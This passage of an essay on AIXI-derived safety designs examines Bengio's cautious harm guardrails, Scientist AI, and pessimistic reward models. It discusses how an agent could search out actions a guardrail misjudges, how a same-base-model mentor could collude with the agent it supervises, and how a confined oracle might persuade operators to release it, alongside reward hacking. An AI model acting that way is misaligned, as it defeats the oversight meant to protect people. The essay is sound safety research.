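for the true world-model $\mu$ and every action $x$. This relies on posterior consistency, which means that the posterior of the true model goes to 1 as data accumulate. Once the true model has more weight than any other, the proof takes one line:

$$w(\mu \mid D)\, h_{\tilde{\nu}}(x) \;\geq\; w(\tilde{\nu} \mid D)\, h_{\tilde{\nu}}(x) \;\geq\; w(\mu \mid D)\, h_\mu(x)$$

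Dividing by $w(\mu \mid D)$ gives the bound.

The theorem assumes that the list of hypotheses is countable, that no two of them make identical predictions, and that the true one has a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when the true hypothesis is missing. If a coin is fair but the predictor considers only a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails, its posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and in the other. If a guardrail's hypotheses disagreed about whether an action was harmful, its estimate of the harm would swing in the same way.

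The theorem doesn't give the size of $N$. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the true model's posterior odds against a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so rivals that make similar predictions take longest to eliminate. Until then, the cautious rule can give a lower risk estimate than the posterior-weighted average. Suppose the posterior probability is 0.01 that the pipe is cracked and 0.99 that it is sound. The products of posterior and risk are 0.006 for a cracked pipe and 0.0099 for a sound one, so the rule uses the sound-pipe model and estimates the risk at 0.01, while the average is about 0.016.

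### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations aren't independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. The posterior of the true model may then never approach 1, since some hypotheses differ only about actions the agent has never tried. But with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The proof is the same gambler's-fortune argument as for the pessimistic agent. It leads to a weak bound:

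$$h_\mu(x) \leq \sup_\nu \frac{w(\nu \mid D)\, h_\nu(x)}{\delta\, w(\mu)}$$

In the plant, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, the right side is 0.06/0.005 = 12. This bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A stronger bound is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that pass the pessimistic imitator's test. A hypothesis passes if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta\, w(\mu)$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the bound is at least the true risk at all times and for all actions at once. This version doesn't require the hypotheses to be distinct, but the true model still needs a positive prior weight.

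The four checks give these results for the valve:

| Check | Estimated risk | Decision at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.081 | Allow |
| Largest product | 0.6 | Reject |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.05 | 0.6 | Reject |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.2 | 0.05 | Allow |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the cracked pipe drops out of the set, and the estimate meant to be cautious falls below the average. A 95% guarantee with a prior weight of 0.1 requires $\alpha$ below 0.005.

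A realistic prior weight would be far smaller, because the true hypothesis has to describe harm as well as the world. So $\alpha$ would have to be about as close to 0 as the pessimistic agent's $\beta$ is to 1. The guardrail has one advantage here, because records of past accidents are evidence about what counts as harm and can raise the weight of the true hypothesis before the guardrail goes into use.

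### Harm and the record of harm

A guardrail that learns about harm from records has the same problem as in the example of the camera and the magic box. One hypothesis predicts harm itself, and another predicts what somebody will record as harm. Accurate records fit both hypotheses equally well, and a false record is evidence against the first, which is the right one.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both hypotheses in the set until the first failure. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the right hypothesis, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. Like the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, this protects only against a first occurrence. One accidental failure of the records could remove the right hypothesis from the set.

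### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the checks in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten levers, each with ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. A lever's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. The agent knows each lever's features and starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best lever in a typical game, so the levers with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The game also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every lever.

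They ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the average, the two cautious rules, and a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true risk:

- With a low threshold, the cheating and average-based guardrails almost eliminated explosions. With higher thresholds, the average-based one allowed many explosions and generally earned less than the cheating one.
- The largest-product rule and the set rule with a small $\alpha$ rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward.
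- The set rule with $\alpha$ near 1 rejected few actions. Explosions were frequent, and at a threshold of 0.1 they came early enough to reduce the reward as well.
- With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the set rule performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

The experiment shows a trade-off between missed harm and refused actions, but it doesn't show that caution is better than averaging. Its setup also favours averaging, because the program drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The case for caution is strongest when the prior may be wrong, which this game didn't test.

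Even perfect knowledge of the risk didn't make a threshold of 0.1 safe. If every action has a 10% risk, an agent has only about a 7% chance of surviving 25 actions. A threshold of 0.01 still allows a total risk of up to 22% over the same 25 actions. A guardrail for a long-lived agent therefore has to limit the total risk over the agent's life, not only the risk of each action.

In a separate test of 10,000 games without a guardrail, the set rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. The theorem gives no guarantee here unless $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. But for levers with a true risk of 0.5, the rule usually underestimated the risk when $\alpha$ was large. Its overestimates were mostly for safer levers, where overestimating was least useful.

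### Scientist AI

A guardrail for the real world needs a predictor that can estimate the consequences of almost any action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building one, called Scientist AI. One component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientist AI would check agents, help human scientists with their research, and help developers build more capable AI safely. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

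Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a more detailed design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Software first separates facts in the training data, such as measurements and proven theorems, from records of what people have said. "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates upward" enters the data as a fact about the society. The predictor assigns a probability to the separate hypothesis that the Earth accelerates upward. Users can therefore ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

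Before the system releases an answer, it compares the probability of harm if it does so with the probability if it stays silent. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of success, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. (LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI.)

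The 2026 design measures an increase in risk by the change in the logarithm of the odds, so the check is strict when the starting risk is small and lenient when it is large. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to ten in a million multiplies the odds by ten, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. A threshold between the two would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds far more expected harm. Designers could avoid this by also limiting the absolute increase in risk.

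### Could the predictor have goals of its own?

A guardrail is no use if the predictor has its own reasons to let dangerous actions through. The 2026 design therefore forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases a prediction, a requirement called consequence-invariance. The main theorem then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

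$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of untrained predictors that are dangerous at any single level of training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

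The theorem doesn't prove that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that a major disaster would require many coordinated false answers, which few predictors would give by chance and which training never rewards. In a discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side points out that developers normally make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, which gives the model no goal. The other side replies that the best-fitting model may itself pursue goals, because such models are unusually general. If so, dangerous predictors could be common among the accurate ones, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be large. The 2026 paper answers that a predictor that keeps understating harm departs from the true posterior and so has a higher loss than an honest one. This argument is convincing for a predictor trained almost to perfection, but less so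 for one whose training stops well short of that.

### Progress by late 2026

The published case for the design is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper states what the sorting software must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. One approach would be to fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective, though Bengio and colleagues intend to train the final predictor from scratch. Wiblin notes in a summary of his interview with Bengio that this would be expensive at full scale.

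In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to LawZero (2026), the money will pay for more researchers and dedicated computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with the guardrail as the first use.

### Who decides what counts as harm

A guardrail can block only what its designers count as harm. The 2024 proposal doesn't require them to write a rule defining harm, but it does need data about harm, and it leaves the source of that data to future work. If the designers describe harm in ordinary language, the predictor can treat each reading of the description as a separate hypothesis. A cautious guardrail then rejects an action if it is too risky under a sufficiently plausible reading.

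Bengio and colleagues (2026) concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that their definition needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. The predictor isn't trained to avoid harm, so training doesn't reward it for exploiting loopholes in the definition.

This reply works for a system that only answers questions. It is weaker when the guardrail checks a reward-maximising agent, which does gain from loopholes. For example, if harm is defined as injury or death, the agent may still empty people's bank accounts. Listing what to forbid is easier than writing down everything people value, but a capable agent will look for whatever the list omits.

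### When the estimates are wrong

The 2024 bounds hold for exact posteriors, which nobody can compute for the real world. A neural network would have to approximate them, and the agent might learn which actions the network misjudges. Suppose the network wrongly approves one dangerous action in a million. An agent that searches through ten million dangerous actions would find, on average, ten that pass. With exact posteriors, searching wouldn't help the agent, because the stronger bound covers all actions at once.

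Bengio acknowledges this problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the probability is unreliable. The 2026 paper supports this by showing that, given enough computation, the predictor is rarely confident where the true posterior is not. But "rarely" is measured over the questions the predictor normally receives, and an agent looking for loopholes would choose unusual ones. The paper's guarantees do not cover deliberately misleading questions, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

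### When predictions change events

A predictor can influence events even if it never acts. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an AI confined to answering questions might still persuade its operators to release it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that telling the predictor to choose whichever forecast is better for humanity would raise the same problem of specifying goals that an agent does. It recommends a predictor that ignores the effects of its own forecast.

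The 2025 proposal does this by estimating what would happen if the predictor didn't exist or had no influence. That estimate may be wrong once people read it. If publishing any forecast raised the bank's risk from 10% to 20%, the forecast would still be 10%. The 2026 design instead calculates what would follow from each possible forecast, and separate code searches for one that would still be accurate after publication, in this case 20%. If several forecasts qualify, the code chooses among them using written criteria that people can inspect. If none qualify, it can choose one that comes close. The predictor therefore doesn't make the choice, but somebody still has to decide which self-fulfilling forecast is better.

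A guardrail has fewer ways to influence events because it can only allow or reject an action. It resembles a design from the 2017 paper that lets the AI choose only from a short list of answers thought to be safe. But as with the 2026 algorithm that can abstain, rejection is safe only if the agent can stop without causing harm.

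## From idealised agents to trained systems

The guardrail's bounds hold only for exact posteriors, and the other designs depend on similar idealisations. To use any of them in a trained system, developers would have to approximate the calculations, work with a set of hypotheses that does not include a true model of the world, choose settings that depend on unknown constants, and run the agent on computers that it can affect.

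### What the theorems take for granted

The proofs for the pessimistic agent of 2020 and the Golden Handcuffs agent rely on doomed copies, which predict ruin after some new event. An exact mixture over all programs contains them automatically. A trained approximation won't learn them from experience, because the ruin they predict never happens, so it has them only if its designers find a way to add them.

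The approximation would also have to be very precise. With an $L$ of a million, the Golden Handcuffs agent must hand control to a mentor once it assigns a probability of about two in a million to permanent ruin. A network that rounded probabilities below one in 100,000 to zero would miss many of the dangers meant to stop the agent. Performance suffers less from approximation, since a planner with slightly wrong estimates usually loses only a little reward.

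Ebtekar and Cohen describe an equivalent way to build their agent, which shows how much its caution depends on the prior. The designers can keep the range of possible rewards at 0 to 1 but compress the true rewards into the top of it, between 0.99 and 1 for an $L$ of 99. AIXI then becomes cautious because its prior still includes worlds in which the reward drops to 0. The same change would probably not affect a network trained by reinforcement learning. Many training methods subtract the average reward and rescale the result before each update, which undoes the compression, and nothing in the network's training indicates that a reward of 0 is possible.

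A missing true model (the failure of realizability) matters most for the performance theorems. In the proof for the Golden Handcuffs agent, the total prediction error is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, however long the agent runs. If the best available model makes a small mistake at every step, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. The proof multiplies this total by a factor that grows as $T^{2/3}$, because the rollouts from which the agent learns about its mentors become rarer. The resulting bound on the shortfall soon exceeds the largest shortfall possible.

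The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem holds even if none of the agent's models is true, unlike the guarantees for the 2020 agent, the imitators and the guardrail. But the bound on how often the Golden Handcuffs agent defers for safety contains the same $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ term, which is infinite when the true model has zero weight. Without a true model, the agent may therefore be safe but never stop handing control to its mentors.

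The choice of universal machine affects every guarantee that involves program length. Theorists can ignore the fixed length of an interpreter, but it matters to designers who have to pick a number for $L$, because a 100-bit interpreter could multiply the required $L$ by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Designers could choose a programming language with short names for the disasters they fear, but then they would have to define each disaster, which the theorem was meant to make unnecessary. In a trained network, the architecture, the data and the training method take the place of the universal machine, and nobody knows the corresponding constants.

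The last gap is that AIXI's theory puts the agent outside its world. A trained system's weights, its reward program and any safety trigger are stored on computers that the system may be able to reach. BoMAI's theorem assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and the other proofs assume that a mentor gets control whenever the agent's rules require it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* partly repairs the theory. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they can learn about the world from their own actions. Their predictions converge to the truth if their hypotheses include the true joint behaviour of agent and environment, a condition called a grain of truth. The paper uses reflective oracles to meet this condition for a class that includes all computable universes. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs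 that can themselves consult the oracle.

This repair applies to prediction and doesn't restore the safety theorems. It also means that two copies of such an agent can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory recommends that both defect, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AI systems made from the same base model may be similar in this way. A mentor or guardrail built from the same base model as the agent it supervises might therefore cooperate with that agent at people's expense. The theorems about mentors rule this out only by assuming that the mentor is safe.

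### Do neural networks prefer simple explanations?

Ebtekar and Cohen hope to approximate their agent because recent work suggests that deep neural networks succeed by approximating Solomonoff induction (prediction with Solomonoff's prior). They cite two 2024 papers, by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Lotfi and colleagues, and experiments on very small networks.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) asked why networks with far more parameters than data points don't just memorise their data. They studied functions that map seven bits to one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, and so $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They drew 100 million random settings for the parameters of a network with ten layers, each 40 units wide, and recorded which function each setting produced. They used a function's frequency in this sample as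 its prior probability. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they approximated it by measuring how far a compression method could shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs.

A function's prior probability $P(f)$ fell exponentially with its complexity $K(f)$, following the pattern

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a prior probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found this nearly flat distribution in their standard network.

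They then weakened the preference by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution. They trained standard and altered networks on 64 of the inputs until neither kind made mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random gives results no better than chance on the test half. The standard network did well when the target function was simple. The altered network did much worse, even though it still produced the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as an average one. That advantage wasn't enough because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. For very complex targets, both networks did badly.

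Finally, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. This prediction closely matched the functions that the trained networks learned across a thousand different starting points and training sets. Ordinary training thus behaved roughly as if it drew a function at random from a Bayesian posterior.

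On two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity also made more errors. These systems were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the claim that the same principle applies is based on the similar pattern of results.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps explain why networks generalise at all. But the preprint by Mingard and colleagues, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), leaves open whether the connections to Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound". The published version adds that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

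### Why simplicity isn't caution

A general preference for simple functions isn't enough for the safety proofs, which need a lower bound on the probability of simple functions. The formula above gives only an upper bound on the probability of complex ones. Every doomed copy needs at least a certain prior probability, or the agent may do something new without hesitation. An experiment with 128 fixed inputs can't show whether a network has this property, because nothing in the experiment happens over time, so no event can be unprecedented.

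The measure of simplicity also differs. A short program can print the first 128 binary digits of π, so that list is fairly simple under Solomonoff's prior, but a compression method finds no pattern in it. A doomed copy is also simple under Solomonoff's prior, because it is a short program that runs another program and changes that program's output after some event. A network might favour functions with regular outputs and still give almost no weight to such a program.

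A more basic difference is that training produces one function, whereas a Bayesian agent keeps every function in its posterior. Suppose the posterior gives 97% to a model in which a new action is safe and 3% to one in which it is fatal. A Bayesian agent weighs both possibilities. If training draws a single function from this posterior, there is a 97% chance of getting a network that treats the action as safe and a 3% chance of getting one that treats it as certainly fatal. The Bayesian posterior in the experiments describes which network the developers are likely to get, not how uncertain that network's predictions are.

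Training several networks helps only with fairly probable dangers. With five networks, there is an 86% chance that none of them represents the fatal model. For a danger with a probability of two in a million, developers would need about 350,000 networks to have an even chance that at least one represents it. A single network that predicts text can represent uncertainty through the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. But Mingard and colleagues evaluated the labels their networks produced, so they did not test whether the networks' confidence was justified.

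The experiments also don't cover planning. AIXI uses its predictions to work out the consequences of each plan. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that developers of language-model agents usually treat the trained predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour worked in the past. Such an agent may have learned to plan internally, but it doesn't give an explicit estimate of its best plan's value, which the Golden Handcuffs trigger requires. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest a variant that instead checks whether the agent is likely to soon reach a state in which all further rewards are $-L$. A separate predictor could estimate that probability, although it would need well-calibrated uncertainty about events it had never observed.

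In new situations, a preference for simplicity may even make a network less cautious. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is likely to rely on a shortcut, a superficial feature that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a network that grades summaries might learn to favour longer ones, and tests on similar data wouldn't reveal the mistake. The paper proposes training a deliberately small network on the same data. If it succeeded, that would suggest the data contain a shortcut.

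A universal prior would favour the same shortcut at first, but it would still assign some probability to the rival explanations, which a network that has settled on the shortcut does not retain. A pessimistic agent using the prior could then act on the least favourable of those explanations.

### Does a trained system try to maximise reward?

Many of these designs assume an agent that maximises reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that for trained systems "reward is not the optimization target". Reward determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens during training, but the finished system may not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. A coding model that gets a reward whenever its program passes tests might learn to write correct programs, to make tests pass by any means, or to maximise the reward itself. As with the camera and the magic box, these aims lead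 to the same actions unless the model meets a situation where they favour different ones.

Theorists who work on AIXI concede that today's models receive no rewards once they are in use, but argue that future models might. Developers want models to work on longer tasks and keep learning as they go, so a model might receive many updates during a single task. A capable model could probably tell from these updates how well it was doing, and developers might also show it the rewards directly to steer it. Seeking reward would then be useful in every task, and the model would resemble AIXI much more than today's models do.

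Even such a model might end up pursuing something else. If its rewards stopped or changed form after training, it might behave unpredictably. It might reconsider its goals as it came to understand itself better. Or it might have been pursuing a substitute for reward all along that happened to match reward in every situation it had met.

The theorists now take the last two possibilities less seriously. They argue that training has favoured reward, and almost nothing else, across a huge variety of tasks, and that these systems are dangerous only because they generalise well. Suppose a model sought reward until a certain date and some other goal afterwards. If training could produce such an odd rule about goals, it should also produce similarly odd rules about how the world works, and the model would become incompetent on that date.

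This argument is only partly convincing. Experience tends to correct false beliefs about the world, because they make plans fail whatever the goal. But a goal that departs from reward only in untested situations causes no failures in training, and the model can pursue it with all its skill. Such a goal needn't be odd either, since "make the tests pass" may well be a simpler aim than "maximise the number that the training program records". The theorists say that they remain confused about parts of the question, and that a capable system would be dangerous by default whichever side is right.

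AIXI can also fail in a way that looks like having the wrong goal. Its reward comes from the environment, so it has to learn what produces reward. If its prior gives too much weight to a mistaken hypothesis about this, and the agent never does anything that would expose the mistake, it may act on that hypothesis forever. It would appear to pursue a strange goal while still maximising expected reward, so in practice an observer may find it hard to tell whether the agent has a wrong goal or a wrong belief about reward.

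Experiments on reward hacking, such as the one in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, show that training can find and strengthen behaviour that scores well but that the developers don't want. Both sides of the dispute expect this, so the experiments don't settle it. A better test would offer a trained model a new way to increase its reward that training had never strengthened and that served no other likely aim. If the model used it, that would support the view that it pursues reward. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to notice the opportunity or expected to be caught.

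Some designs depend more than others on whether a trained system pursues reward. A possible reward of $-L$ deters only an agent that pursues reward, and the argument that BoMAI has no incentive to seek outside power assumes that it is trying to earn reward in the current episode. A model with some other goal could ignore the penalty and seek outside power. Guardrails that block harmful actions don't depend on the agent's goal, and neither do limits on how far its behaviour may move from a human's.

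### Pessimism in reward models

Developers have already built some pessimism into networks, mainly to stop language models from exploiting errors in a learned reward. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model tends to learn to write answers of that kind.

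Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several reward models and combine their scores in three ways. They take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five reward models score two answers, one sound and one that a single model badly overrates:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
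|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.598 |
| Overrated | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.454 |

The mean favours the overrated answer, and the other two methods favour the sound one. Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. However, models that learn from the same comparisons may share a mistake, and if all five gave the bad answer a score of about 2, every method would choose it. In the theory of the pessimistic agent, a high enough $\beta$ makes it almost certain that the set contains a model that doesn't overrate the answer, but a small ensemble has no such guarantee.

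Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, even when their members are small additions to one shared model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points this out and looks for a measure of uncertainty that uses less of both and that developers can add to a reward model they already have.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use a single reward model and train it to be pessimistic. They start with an ordinary one. For each prompt, a base model writes 64 answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then lowers the score of the chosen answers relative to those of a reference policy, while keeping the reward model accurate about the human comparisons. In symbols, the reward model $r$ minimises

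$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the policy of choosing the answer that $r$ scores highest, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons. The weight $\beta$ limits the pessimism. An answer that ranked first by mistake loses that rank unless the comparisons support its high score.

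They tested the method by training Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, to write summaries. A larger model compared each summary with one written by a person. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which the larger model preferred Pythia's summary, and the divergence is the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without penalty | Divergence |
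|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model without a penalty gave the best result in the table, but it beat the standard combination of an ordinary reward model and a penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. On this task, then, pessimism replaced the penalty without adding much. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the method scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the standard combination and 95.0% for the best rival method.

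The paper also proves that the method can match any best-of-many policy that the data cover well. The proof again assumes realizability, meaning here that the network can represent the true reward function. The bound is also loose. It contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ when rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and it shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. With $R = 5$ and generous values for the other terms, the bound falls below the largest possible gap only after more than seven million comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover the policies without a penalty in the table, because they came from a different training method.

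This is close to Cohen's idea of replacing the search for the worst world-model with an adversary, since both methods look for the least favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. But the hypotheses here are about the quality of single answers, so there are no traps and no mentor to take over. The pessimism also covers only the kinds of answer that the base model is likely to write, whereas a doomed copy exists for every simple event. The most successful policy moved very far from the reference policy, so a pessimistic reward doesn't by itself keep a model close to familiar behaviour. Xu and colleagues note that they tested only small models, with a fixed set of comparisons.

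### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation announced in July 2026, wants to connect the theory to working systems. Its founders include Ebtekar and Wyeth. They plan to study dangers and remedies in variants of AIXI, then port the most promising remedies to agents based on language models and test them there. Cohen's work on conservative agents mainly inspired the remedies. The founders also want to make the scientific case that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, partly by showing how proposed safety measures fail.

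Applying a theorem to a trained system requires a trainable substitute for each part of the theorem. Theorists in this tradition suggest training only on short-term feedback in place of BoMAI's single-episode objective. In place of pessimism, they suggest detecting inputs unlike those in training, perhaps with a model made of several specialised networks. Both are only rough equivalents. Training on short-term feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue only short-term goals, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem that also limits Plaut and colleagues' help-seeking agent.

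The founders say they don't know how closely powerful agents will resemble AIXI. They expect practical remedies to work only if alignment is fairly easy and superintelligence arrives somewhat later than many people fear. They also warn that visible progress on prototypes can tempt a safety organisation to optimise for the wrong thing. Even a perfect theory of how networks generalise would not settle which generalisation people should want.

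Some critics worry that the research could speed up the development of dangerous systems. One asks whether a working variant of AIXI would go well, and what AIXI Labs would do with a discovery that made such agents more capable. The reply is that AIXI Labs won't recommend training language models to be more like AIXI, and would sooner advise against it. A defender of the research concedes that the worry has some basis, since at least one start-up wants to build AIXI, but argues that engineers usually find new capabilities before theorists can explain them, and that any alignment research that achieves something could contribute to capabilities.

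That reply is stronger for some parts of the programme than for others. A rule that makes an agent defer to a mentor is unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful agent, but a theory that explained why networks generalise could help anyone who trains them. Pessimistic reward models are in between, because a model that doesn't exploit errors in its reward is both safer and more useful to its developers.

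When the organisation launched, its projects were mostly theoretical, and it planned to do more experiments starting with its next round of fellowships. An experiment can show whether an agent defers when it meets a danger the testers anticipated. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that theory is still necessary to predict whether a good result will carry over to untested situations.
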